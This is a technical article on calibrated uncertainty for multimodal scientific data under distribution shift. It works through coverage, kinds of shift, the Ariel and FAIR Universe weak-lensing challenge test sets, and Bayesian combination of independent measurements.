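# Calibrated Uncertainty from Multimodal Scientific Data under Distribution Shift

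## What a calibrated prediction is, and why a shift can break it

A model's uncertainty is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a model gives calibrated 90% intervals for the temperatures of a thousand stars, about nine hundred of the true temperatures lie inside them. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, credit meteorologists with much of the methodology for checking such forecasts. Models in astronomy, chemistry, medicine and Earth observation now need the same checks under harder conditions. They often combine several kinds of measurement, called modalities, and they are applied to data that differ from their training data. This difference, called a distribution shift, can arise when the new data come from a new telescope or from fainter stars, or when the training data came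 from a simulator.

### One star, three measurements

Suppose an astronomer wants to estimate the age of a star whose brightness varies, with an uncertainty, from three kinds of data. A survey telescope measures the star's brightness every few nights to produce a light curve, which is a list of brightnesses over time. A spectrograph splits the star's light by wavelength, and a camera takes an image of the star and its surroundings.

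As data, the three records have little in common. Angeloudi, Audenaert and colleagues (2024), in *The Multimodal Universe*, a 100-terabyte collection of astronomical observations for machine learning, describe an image as

$$I = S * \Pi + n,$$

where $S$ is the light on the sky, $\Pi$ the blur that the telescope adds, $*$ the operation of blurring one by the other, and $n$ the noise. A spectrum obeys the same equation in one dimension, with the spectrograph's own blur in place of $\Pi$. Both come on a grid, though the spectrum may have 7,000 wavelength bins where the image has a handful of colour bands. The light curve has no grid at all. Its points fall sparsely and irregularly in time and in colour, with large errors for faint sources. The noise comes in different forms too: the collection stores an inverse variance for images and spectra, and an error on each flux measurement for light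 curves.

Rizhko and Bloom (2024), in *AstroM^3*, had to fit records like these into one model, combining light curves, spectra and catalogue data for variable stars. They cropped long light curves to 200 points and padded short ones with zeros, using a mask to mark the padding. They interpolated every spectrum onto steps of 2 ångströms. The worst gaps were whole missing modalities. Their source catalogues listed 687,695 variables in one band and 378,861 in another, but matching them to a spectroscopic survey gave only 41,204 spectra, so most stars had none. They kept only objects with complete data in the ten largest classes, about 21,400 in total, which excluded most of the catalogue from training.

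Rizhko and Bloom classified 94% of stars correctly with all three modalities, compared with 91.5% with the best single one. Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2025), in *Machine-learning inference of stellar properties using integrated photometric and spectroscopic data*, give a clearer example of the benefit of combining modalities. Young stars and synchronized binaries, where a companion keeps an older star spinning fast, have nearly identical light curves, but a model that combined light curves with spectra separated the two groups.

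### Two words with two meanings

"Multimodal" can mean that data come from several modalities or that a distribution has several peaks. From the light curve alone, the age of a fast-spinning star could have a distribution with two peaks, one for a young star and one for an old star in a binary. Statisticians call that distribution multimodal, even though the data come from one modality. Adding the spectrum makes the data multimodal but may leave the distribution with only one peak. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Thiele, 2026) uses "multimodal posteriors" to mean posteriors with several peaks. Keeping "multimodal" for the data and saying "several peaks" for the distribution helps avoid confusion.

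"Calibration" has two meanings here. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, defines it as an operation on an instrument that relates known standards to the instrument's readings, then uses that relation to turn a reading into a measurement result. An astronomer, for example, uses a lamp with known emission lines to find which wavelength lands on which pixel. Statistical calibration concerns how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers on geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, for any measure of statistical calibration. They found none, and every mention of "calibration" referred to the sensor.

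Instrument calibration and probability calibration do not imply each other. A model trained on spectra with a constant wavelength offset can have perfectly calibrated probabilities because it learned with the offset in place. Repairing the spectrograph can break that calibration, since the new spectra no longer have the offset the model learned with.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Write $x$ for everything measured and $y$ for the quantity wanted. The model's output is a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of $y$ given $x$. Let $\hat q_\tau(x)$ be the value below which the model places a share $\tau$ of that probability. A 90% interval $C(x)$ then runs from $\hat q_{0.05}(x)$ to $\hat q_{0.95}(x)$. Its coverage in a population $P$ is the share of cases in which it contains the truth:

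$$\mathrm{cov}_P(C) = \Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\{\,Y \in C(X)\,\}.$$

Predictive distributions are too narrow if coverage falls below the stated level (*Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, 2026) and too wide if coverage exceeds it.

Calibration asks for agreement at every level $\tau$. The marginal version holds on average over the population, and the conditional version holds for each input:

$$\Pr\{Y \le \hat q_\tau(X)\} = \tau \qquad\text{(marginal)}$$

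$$\Pr\{Y \le \hat q_\tau(X) \mid X = x\} = \tau \qquad\text{(conditional)}$$

(Gneiting and colleagues use "marginal calibration" differently, to mean that the average forecast distribution equals the long-run distribution of outcomes.) For classifiers, the usual condition is intermediate in strength. Of all the objects the model gives a 70% chance of being a binary, 70% should be binaries.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of how far marginal and conditional coverage can differ. A doctor gives each patient a 95% interval for the effect of a blood-pressure drug. The intervals can contain the true effect for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, if coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate. A conditional guarantee would prevent this, but the paper cites a proof that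 no method can provide one without assumptions about the distribution, unless its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every continuous input. The paper then considers a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Any method that meets it does essentially no better than giving everyone a 99.5% interval. Useful conditional claims therefore require something extra, such as smoothness or a restricted collection of groups.

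Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distributions, whether or not they are correct. Gneiting and colleagues advise forecasters to maximise it subject to calibration, and illustrate this with a toy example. Each day a state $\mu$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an outcome is drawn from $N(\mu, 1)$. The ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 1)$, which gives a 90% interval 3.29 units wide. A second forecaster ignores $\mu$ and issues $N(0, 2)$ every day, which gives an interval 4.65 units wide. Across all days, both intervals cover 90% of outcomes, but the second forecaster's interval covers 98% when $\mu = 0$ and only 25% when $\mu = 3$. Similarly, a model that ignored the star's spectrum could pass a marginal calibration test.

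### Noise, ignorance and the uncertainty of the answer

The error bar on a brightness measurement is part of $x$ and differs from the uncertainty in the age. Even a nearly noiseless light curve leaves the age very uncertain if young stars and binaries can both produce it, while a fairly noisy spectrum may be enough to tell them apart.

Even someone who knew the true $p(y \mid x)$ would face some spread in $y$. The usual name for that part is aleatoric uncertainty. The model's ignorance of $p(y \mid x)$ is epistemic uncertainty. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, set out the standard way to include both, which is to average over all the models that the training data $D$ leave plausible:

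$$p(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big],$$

with $\theta$ for a model's parameters. The variance of this average is the mean of the models' own variances plus the variance of their central estimates. If each model gives an age with a spread of 0.3 billion years, and the central estimates scatter by 0.4, the total is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ billion years.

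*JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can lower aleatoric uncertainty, even though textbooks often describe it as irreducible. In multimodal work, a spectrum added to a light curve is such a feature. The extra feature can also raise epistemic uncertainty, which textbooks often describe as the part that more data will remove, because the model must learn a larger space that the data cover more sparsely. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two overlapping classes.

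*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where the other half of the description fails. There are two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin $J$. At input 0 the labels are random flips independent of $J$, and at input 1 the label equals $J$. The training data all come from input 0, but the model must predict the label at input 1. No amount of additional data from input 0 provides information about $J$, while a single labelled case at input 1 reveals it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Similarly, if the bright stars in a training set carry no information about something that matters only in faint ones, collecting more bright stars will not reduce the uncertainty about it. The construction is extreme, and even a small share of faint stars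 in the training data would eventually reduce that uncertainty, but the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to that share.

### What can shift

The joint distribution of measurements and answers factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Most names for shifts specify which factor changes and which stays fixed. In the table, $z$ is the star's true physical state and $m$ indicates which measurements exist.

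| Kind of shift | What moves | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | More faint stars, measured in the same way |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A field with more old stars |
| Changed relation (concept shift) | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | A revised stellar model assigns new ages to the same spectra |
| Changed instrument | $p(x \mid z)$, and through it $p(x \mid y)$ | $p(z)$ and $p(y)$ | A noisier spectrograph |
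| Missing modality | $p(m \mid x, y)$ | $p(x, y)$ for complete data | No spectrum for most stars |
| Simulation gap | $p(x \mid y)$, often $p(y)$ too | Nothing for certain | Training on synthetic spectra |

The first three definitions are standard, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives them in this form. Covariate shift leaves the relation to be learned unchanged, so a conditionally calibrated model stays calibrated, but the shift can break the calibration of a model that is only marginally calibrated. For example, if a model's 90% intervals cover 94% of bright stars and 74% of faint ones, they cover 90% of a sample in which 80% of the stars are bright. In a deeper survey with 30% bright stars, they cover only 80%, though the intervals are no worse for any individual star.

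Label shift changes $p(y \mid x)$, by Bayes' rule. Suppose that half the fast-spinning stars in the training data are young, and that the model correctly gives one of them an 80% chance of being young, or odds of 4 to 1. In a field where only a tenth of these stars are young, a star with the same measurements has odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, but the model still outputs 80%.

Sources disagree about how to classify a change of instrument. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts differences between scanners as covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) puts them in a separate category, acquisition shift, in which $p(x \mid z)$ changes while the anatomy $z$ does not. A simple example supports the separate category. Suppose the true value $y$ follows $N(0, 1)$ and the instrument returns $x = y + n$, where the noise $n$ has a standard deviation of 0.5.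 The correct prediction is then $0.8x$ with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the noise doubles, the correct prediction becomes $0.5x$ with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the old model's 90% interval covers only about 63% of cases. Covariate shift requires $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, but here it changes. A change of instrument can be called covariate shift only if $x$ contains enough information about the instrument, such as its noise level, for the same $p(y \mid x)$ to hold before and after. Observing the same object with both instruments helps separate their effects from the object's properties, because $z$ is the same both times. *From stellar light to astrophysical insight* (2025) describes work that does this with stars seen by both the Kepler and TESS space telescopes.

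When a star's spectrum is missing, the correct prediction becomes $p(y \mid x_{\text{curve}}, x_{\text{image}})$, even if the stars themselves have not changed. This distribution averages over all the spectra the star might have had, and it is usually wider than the prediction made with the spectrum. The average assumes that the absence of a spectrum carries no additional information, but a missing spectrum is often informative, because telescopes take spectra of bright stars more readily than of faint ones, and brightness may be correlated with age.

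The simulation gap can contain several of these shifts at once. In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) note that a simulator may differ from the sky in the input physics, the noise, the instrument's response and calibration, and the underlying population. Tests on held-out simulations cannot reveal these differences. Thiele distinguishes a badly trained network from a wrong simulator, and notes that calibration tests on simulated cases can detect only the badly trained network.

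Real shifts rarely fit just one row of the table. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader class that includes both covariate and label shift, because critics have found either one alone too narrow for common tasks. The paper also states that nobody can make meaningful predictions of the new labels without some assumption about the shift.

### Calibration belongs to a model and a population

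The coverage formula depends on $P$, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the population. As a Gaussian example, suppose a model predicts a central estimate $\hat y$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and the standardized error $e = (y - \hat y)/\hat\sigma$ follows $N(0, 1)$ in the old population. The 90% interval is $\hat y \pm 1.645\,\hat\sigma$, which covers the truth whenever $|e| \le 1.645$. Now suppose the population changes but the model stays the same. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

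If the spread of the errors grows by half, $e$ follows $N(0, 1.5^2)$ and the coverage is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.645}{1.5}\right) - 1 = 2\,\Phi(1.097) - 1 \approx 0.73.$$

If instead the errors keep their spread but acquire a bias of one standard deviation, $e$ follows $N(1, 1)$ and the coverage is

$$\Phi(1.645 - 1) - \Phi(-1.645 - 1) = \Phi(0.645) - \Phi(-2.645) \approx 0.74.$$

The model's intervals are exactly as wide as before, so the change can't be detected from its output. Both faults reduce coverage by about the same amount, so the coverage figure can't distinguish them either. With some labelled cases from the new population, they can be distinguished by where the true values fall outside the interval. With the larger spread, about 14% of true values fall beyond each end. With the bias, 26% fall beyond one end and fewer than 1% beyond the other. The larger spread requires intervals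 that are 50% wider. The bias can be corrected by recentring the interval without widening it, whereas widening it until coverage returns to 90% makes it 39% wider.

Losses of this size occur in real measurements. *CalPro* (2026) presents a method of the same name for predicting errors in protein structures, and tests it by training on structures from X-ray crystallography and testing on structures from cryo-electron microscopy. Coverage fell 14 to 18 points short of the 90% target for two standard sources of uncertainty, the confidence score pLDDT and ordinary conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out labelled cases. CalPro fell short by about 4 points, so the size of the loss depends on the method as well as on the shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found the same pattern across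 seven datasets. On familiar data, four conformal methods came close to their nominal coverage everywhere, with a lowest value of 0.946. Coverage declined under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one, where no method that had to answer every case kept its stated level.

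## Stating the target and building test sets that contain the shift

A test set can reveal a loss of coverage only if it contains the shift that causes the loss. The first step in building such a set, taken before any model exists, is to write down what the model has to predict, for which cases, and what will serve as ground truth.

### What to write down first

The quantity to predict is usually narrower than the scientific question. Ariel, a European Space Agency telescope due for launch in 2029, will observe about a thousand planets outside the solar system. Astronomers want to know which gases the planets' atmospheres contain, but the software that processes the raw data estimates the fraction of starlight that a planet blocks at each wavelength as it crosses its star. *A public dataset of Ariel simulated observations* (Mugnai, Yip and colleagues, 2026) uses this fraction, called the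 transit depth, as the target at 283 wavelengths. Correct intervals for the depths do not guarantee correct intervals for the amount of methane, which another model must infer from the whole spectrum. A statement of the target should also specify whether coverage has to hold at each wavelength or for the spectrum as a whole. If errors were independent across wavelengths, all 283 of the 90% intervals would contain the true depths in fewer than one spectrum in a trillion.

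The population of use is the set of cases that will reach the model after any selection by brightness, location, date or referral. It is often wider than the available data. For example, Ariel's targets will range from planets a little larger than Earth to gas giants, but the simulated dataset has only planets of at least ten Earth masses around four stars.

The true value is known exactly in a simulation, but predictions on real data must be checked against a reference measurement that has its own error. Suppose a model estimates stellar ages with a correct standard deviation of 0.3 billion years, and the reference ages have an independent error of 0.4 billion years. The differences between the estimated and reference ages then have a standard deviation of 0.5 billion years, so the model's 90% intervals contain only 68% of the reference ages, even though they contain 90% of the true ones.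 Ignoring the reference error would lead someone to widen intervals that were already correct. If a model is trained on such references, its intervals tend to include the reference error and be too wide for the true age. If the reference error also differs between sites, the model's calibration can appear to change between them when it hasn't.

The last item in the target statement is a list of expected changes, such as a new detector, fainter objects or a revised simulator, with a rough size for each. Developers can test some of these changes by holding out a group already in the data, and others by simulating them. The statement should name any changes that developers can't test either way.

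### Choosing what to hold out

A random split puts data from the same instruments, sites and dates in both the training and test sets, so it measures performance on data similar to the training data. Holding out entire instruments, sites or date ranges tests for failures specific to each kind of shift.

| Held-out part | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | Overfitting to individual cases | Dependence on instrument, site, date or range |
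| Whole instruments | Reliance on one detector's noise and defects | Changes in the objects themselves |
| Whole sites | Reliance on a local population, background or procedure | Which of these caused the loss |
| Later periods | Drift in instruments and populations | Changes that have not happened yet |
| Regions of physical parameters | Poor interpolation or extrapolation | Errors in the simulator or the noise model |
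| Another simulator or other physics | Reliance on one simulator's details | Errors that all the simulators share |

For shifts in physical parameters, holding out values scattered among the training values tests interpolation, while holding out an edge of the range tests extrapolation, which is usually harder. All records of one object also have to stay on the same side of the split. If a star's light curve is in the training set and its spectrum is in the test set, the model may have an easier task than it would with a new star.

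The precision of the result depends more on the number of groups than on the number of cases. If coverage varies from site to site with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over ten sites has a standard error of about 3 points, no matter how many cases each site contributes.

Developers also need some held-out groups for making choices and others for the final test. The Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026) gave entrants training images from one set of camera locations and a labelled validation set, half from those locations and half from held-out ones. Entrants could compare the two halves and use the whole set to fit a correction to their probabilities. About 60% of the public test images came from the training locations, so a correction fitted to the validation set was fitted to a slightly different mix of locations.

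### The Ariel dataset

Each simulated observation in the dataset of Mugnai and colleagues lasts 7.5 hours and combines two modalities. A photometer takes 135,000 images in a single visible band, and a spectrometer takes 11,250 images of infrared light spread across the detector by wavelength. A pipeline must use the dip in brightness as the planet crosses its star to estimate the transit depth and its uncertainty at one photometer wavelength and 282 spectrometer wavelengths. The differences in depth between wavelengths, which carry the information about gases, range from a few parts per million (ppm) of the star's light for small planets to about 1,000 ppm for hot giants. Telescope vibrations and drifts in detector gain add errors of similar size that are correlated in time.

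The test set changes the detector, the stars, the gases and the orbits in stages:

| Set | Number | Stars | Planet radius (Jupiter = 1) | Gases | Detector | Orbit and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 576 | Two | 0.5–1.2 | H₂O, CH₄, CO₂ | A | Fixed |
| Extended training | 97 | Same two | 0.5–1.2 | H₂O, CH₄, CO₂ | A | Varied slightly |
| Test 0 | 104 | Same two | 0.5–1.2 | NH₃, C₂H₂, SO₂, SiO | A | Fixed |
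| Test 1 | 102 | Same two | 0.5–1.2 | As test 0 | B | Fixed |
| Test 2 | 103 | Same two | 0.5–1.2 | As test 0 | C | Fixed |
| Test 3 | 105 | Two new | 0.2–1.5 | As test 0 | A | Fixed |
| Test 4 | 105 | Same two | 0.5–1.2 | HCN, H₂S, AlH, CO | A | Fixed |
| Test 5 | 231 | Same two | 0.5–1.2 | As test 4 | A | Varied widely |

Comparing test 0 with tests 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the detector's bad pixels, sensitivity map and noise. Comparing test 4 with test 5 isolates the effect of the orbits. Test 3 changes both the stars and the range of radii, so a drop in performance there could come from either. Mugnai and colleagues describe tests 0 to 2 as having the training gases, but the table in their paper lists the four gases given here, which differ from the training gases. If the table is right, no test case matches the training conditions, and only a validation sample taken from the training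 set can measure performance under those conditions.

The score uses the Gaussian log-likelihood. For a true depth $x$, a prediction $\hat x$ and a stated standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, it is

$$\ell = -\tfrac12 \log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2) - \frac{(\hat x - x)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

This is a proper scoring rule for a Gaussian forecast. Its sum over all wavelengths and planets, $L$, then goes onto a scale with two fixed points:

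$$\text{score} = \frac{L - L_{\text{naive}}}{L_{\text{ideal}} - L_{\text{naive}}}.$$

The naive forecast gives every planet the mean and standard deviation of the training set. The ideal forecast has no error and a stated uncertainty of 10 ppm. This uncertainty is below the theoretical noise limit, so no real pipeline can reach a score of 1. Understating the uncertainty lowers the log-likelihood more than overstating it by the same factor. If the typical error is $r$, stating an uncertainty of $r/2$ instead of $r$ lowers the log-likelihood by 0.81 per wavelength, while stating $2r$ lowers it by 0.32.

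### What the Ariel baselines got wrong

Mugnai and colleagues trained two neural baselines. Both use one network to estimate the planet's average depth from the total light and a second to estimate how the depth varies around that average. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures the spread of the results.

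The better baseline scored 0.502 on familiar planets and 0.425 on the test set, both from the best of four training splits. Its typical error rose from 86 to 542 ppm. (The paper labels these values mean squared errors, but their components add in quadrature, as root-mean-square errors do.) The other baseline scored 0.468 and 0.423, even though it predicted nearly the same spectral shape for every planet and only moved it up or down. A model can therefore get a respectable score on this scale without providing any information about the gases.

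The paper also separates the better baseline's error into error in the average depth, which rose from 79 to 530 ppm under shift, and error in the shape of the spectrum, which rose from 40 to 110 ppm. Error in the average depth thus accounts for about 96% of the squared error under shift. This error moves all 283 points together, so averaging over wavelengths will not reduce it.

About 35 test planets had much deeper transits than any in training, and their predicted average depths were wrong by 5–10% or more. These planets almost certainly belong to test 3. Transit depth is roughly the squared ratio of the planet's radius to the star's, so it is at most about 0.65% for the training planets but about 1.7% for the largest planet around the smaller new star. An error of 5–10% on that planet is 850 to 1,700 ppm. Much of the loss may therefore come from extrapolating to a few planets rather than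 from the new detectors or gases. Separate scores for the six cases would show whether it does, but the published baseline scores pool them.

The stated uncertainties were about the same size on familiar and shifted planets. Mugnai and colleagues multiplied them by 0.7 on the validation set, which improved the score to 0.519, and by 1.4 on the test set, which improved it to 0.457. The uncertainties were evidently too large on familiar planets and too small on shifted ones, so no single multiplier can correct both. Choosing the right multiplier for a new population also requires labels from that population.

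Adding 50 test planets to the training set halved the test error to 271 ppm and raised the score to 0.491. With 400 added, the error was 185 ppm and the score was 0.488. Mugnai and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves faster than calibration, but the score also made most of its gain with the first 50 planets. The error on the original population rose from 88 to 108 ppm with 50 planets added and to 151 ppm with 400.

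A simpler pipeline without a neural network shows that coverage can fail even without a change in population. On 46 observations with only basic noise, its one-standard-deviation intervals contained 68.6% of the true depths, almost exactly the expected share. When vibration and gain drift were included, the intervals contained only 17%, and the estimated depths were about 100 ppm too small. Both runs used the same formula for the error bars, but the processing did not properly remove the correlated errors from vibration and gain drift.

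Blanchard, Casino and Gierschendorf (2025), in *NeurIPS2024 Ariel Data Challenge*, describe the same shift as entrants. They knew that the hidden test set had new stars, so they scored each validation fold separately on the two training stars. This check was too easy because both stars were seen through one detector, while the hidden set also differed in detector, gases and radii. When they went from 10 to 158 input features, their validation score rose from 35% to 55%, but their score on the final hidden set fell from 38% to 33%. Their last model scored 66% in validation and 50% on the hidden set. Validation also ranked some models in the wrong order. Their fifth version scored higher than their sixth in validation (60% to 56%) but lower on the hidden set (40% to 45%).

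### The FAIR Universe lensing challenge

The Ariel test changes many things at once. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a cosmology competition that allows a cleaner comparison. The competition's two final test sets differ mainly in whether the training data included the same target values. It uses only one kind of data, maps of matter inferred from weak gravitational lensing, which is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them.

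Entrants had to estimate two parameters from each noisy map of 1,424 by 176 pixels and give a standard deviation for each estimate. The parameters were $\Omega_m$, the density of matter in the universe, and $S_8$, which measures how strongly matter clumps. The organisers simulated 101 cosmologies, or pairs of these values, and made 256 training maps from each. Every map also had its own draw of three nuisance parameters, which affect the data but are not the target. Two describe how black holes and star formation rearrange matter, and the third is an error in the galaxies' estimated distances. The simulations for each cosmology took about 20,000 processor-hours apiece, which is why there were only 101 cosmologies.

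For each map $i$, with $\theta$ standing for either parameter, the score was

$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\theta \in \{\Omega_m, S_8\}}\left[\frac{(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_{\theta,i}^2} + \log \hat\sigma_{\theta,i}^2 + 10^3(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2\right].$$

Apart from constants, the first two terms are $-2$ times the Gaussian log-likelihood used for Ariel. The third adds a penalty for poor central estimates, even when their error bars correctly reflect the size of the errors. The best strategy is still to report the true mean and standard deviation given the map. A traditional analysis based on the power spectrum, a summary of how clumpy matter is at each scale, scored 4.58 on the public test maps, and a simple neural network scored 8.52.

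The organisers tested the leading entries on two final sets. Holdout A had 6,000 new maps from the 101 training cosmologies, and holdout B had 4,020 maps from ten unseen cosmologies. The entries stated each uncertainty as one standard deviation, so the true value should fall within the stated range about 68% of the time.

| Team | Score on A | Coverage on A | Score on B | Coverage on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
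| Cmbagent | 11.703 | 70.0% | Outside the top three | – |
| Transatlantic Dream Team | 11.654 | 70.9% | 10.988 | 68.2% |
| Shubhojit | 11.599 | 65.8% | 11.361 | 66.2% |
| THUML | 11.519 | – | 11.051 | 67.3% |

Shubhojit came third on A and first on B, with an ensemble of small networks of about 472,000 parameters each. Cmbagent, whose entrants used AI agents to propose and write much of their method, came first on A but did not reach the top three on B. The winner therefore depends on the test set. In January 2026, *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026) reported that the Cmbagent team had beaten domain experts to win the challenge, but Shubhojit wins on the average of A and B.

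### Why the rankings changed

The Cmbagent team split training and validation maps by nuisance parameters, as the organisers recommended in their starting kit, so every cosmology appeared in both sets. The public leaderboard's 4,000 maps came from the same 101 cosmologies. A network could therefore score well on both the validation set and the leaderboard by recognising which of the 101 cosmologies a map came from, without learning how maps change between them. The team had also switched to an inference method that averages over a fixed grid of parameter values, which raised its test score from 11.02 to 11.42. Some of that gain probably depended on the true values being among those in the training data.

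Others made the same choice. In *Inferring Cosmological Parameters with CNN K-Fold Ensembling*, Zhang (2025) divided the 256 nuisance draws into five folds with the same cosmologies in each, and noted obvious overfitting in an early model. That entry placed sixth, and its scores of 11.42 and 10.87 appear to be for A and B. Dai and colleagues now say they could have warned entrants about the overlap.

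Coverage hardly changed between A and B. The Transatlantic Dream Team's coverage fell by under three points, to almost exactly the target, while its score fell by 0.67. If its errors were Gaussian, the change in coverage would explain only about 0.2 of the 0.67. The rest must come from larger errors with correspondingly wider error bars, from a few very bad misses, or from unseen cosmologies that were harder to measure. The published results do not break coverage down by cosmology, so coverage that is too high for some cosmologies and too low for others could also cancel in the average.

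Ten cosmologies is also a very small sample. Dai and colleagues treat the five entries below Shubhojit on B, with scores from 10.988 to 11.051, as tied. They checked the rankings by resampling individual predictions 10,000 times, which accounts for chance in the choice of maps but not in the choice of cosmologies. They have since built a larger test set from 82 unseen cosmologies and plan to release it after the competition's second phase ends.

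Coverage that is right on average over the nuisance parameters could still be wrong for a real survey. Each test map had a fresh draw from the same ranges as in training, but a real survey has one set of values, which may lie near the edge of those ranges. The organisers' earlier particle physics competition, on measuring the strength of a Higgs boson signal, was closer to the real situation. In *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*, Chakkappai explains that the test data were shifted by nuisance parameters whose values entrants did not know. The final phase ran 1,000 trials of 100 simulated experiments, each trial with one true signal strength. According to FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* results page, the three winning teams averaged between 66.6% and 67.0% coverage, but the third team's intervals were about 77% wider than the narrowest among the three.

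### What neither holdout can test

Holdouts A and B came from the same simulation code as the training maps and used the same ranges for the nuisance parameters. Like any held-out simulations, they cannot reveal an error in the code, such as an incorrect model of how black holes redistribute gas.

The Transatlantic Dream Team's work suggests that a change of simulator can lower the score far more than a change of cosmology. To get more training data, the team made 100,000 maps of 10,000 cosmologies with a cruder simulator that needs less compute. Pretraining on these maps helped, but a mismatch between the two simulators kept the validation score below −20, compared with 11.66 for the team's best model on the challenge's own simulations. That gap is more than 31 points, while the team lost only 0.67 on unseen cosmologies. The gap between a good simulator and the sky should be smaller, because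 the team's simulator was deliberately crude, but holdout B does not measure it.

The challenge's second phase addresses this kind of change. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe its design in an earlier paper with the same main title, published in April. Part of the test set comes from simulations with different physical assumptions, and entrants see no examples from that part and aren't told what changed. They no longer estimate cosmological parameters, but instead submit a number for each map that should be higher the less the map resembles the training data.

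The organisers then set 100 thresholds that would wrongly flag between 0.1% and 5% of ordinary maps, and average the share of altered maps that each threshold catches. The thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to the strictest. Random numbers score 0.013. Of the organisers' three baselines, the power spectrum scored 0.214, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs each map) scored 0.131, and the network from the first phase scored 0.105.

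Among the baselines, the power spectrum scored by far the worst at estimating parameters but scores best at detecting changed physics. This is probably because the first-phase network reduces each map to two numbers, and the baseline can nearly always fit those by adjusting two cosmological parameters, even when the map is altered. The power spectrum keeps more numbers than the fit has parameters, so an altered map can leave a visible mismatch. Still, the best baseline misses nearly four in five altered maps at these thresholds.

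The second phase accepted entries until October 2026, and the paper reporting the first phase's results describes it as ongoing. In May, Xu and Borrett (2026, *Beyond AI as Assistants*) applied a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite detection code and keep the versions that score best. The score rose over successive rounds, a result they call preliminary. Such a search can adapt to the specific physics behind the test maps, much as first-phase entrants adapted to 101 cosmologies, so its final code needs to be tested on altered physics that was not used in the scoring.

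## Combining different measurements into one predictive distribution

A star's light curve and its spectrum can each yield a predictive distribution for its age. Multiplying the two distributions is the simplest way to combine them, but it assumes that their errors are unrelated. A network trained on both measurements together can learn how the errors are related if its training data contain that relationship.

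### The rule for independent measurements

Let $\theta$ be the quantity to estimate, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two measurements of the same object. Suppose that for an object with known $\theta$, one measurement carries no further information about the other, so that $p(x_1, x_2 \mid \theta) = p(x_1 \mid \theta)\,p(x_2 \mid \theta)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\theta \mid x_1, x_2) \;\propto\; p(x_1 \mid \theta)\,p(x_2 \mid \theta)\,p(\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\theta \mid x_1)\,p(\theta \mid x_2)}{p(\theta)}.$$

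Here $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the distribution of $\theta$ before any measurement. Both $p(\theta \mid x_1)$ and $p(\theta \mid x_2)$ contain the prior, so their product contains it twice, and dividing by $p(\theta)$ removes the extra copy. With $M$ measurements, the divisor is $p(\theta)^{M-1}$.

Suppose a tenth of the fast-spinning stars in a survey are young, and one star's light curve and spectrum each raise its probability of being young to 50%. Each measurement multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. Together they give odds of $\tfrac19 \times 9 \times 9 = 9$, or a 90% chance. Multiplying the two probabilities and renormalizing without dividing by the prior would give 50%, the same as either measurement alone.

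For a continuous quantity, the same mistake makes intervals too narrow. If $\theta$ follows $N(0,1)$ and each of two measurements adds independent noise of variance 1, the correct posterior variance is 1/3. Counting the prior twice reduces it to 1/4 and pulls the estimate towards zero, so the 90% intervals contain the true value only 82% of the time.

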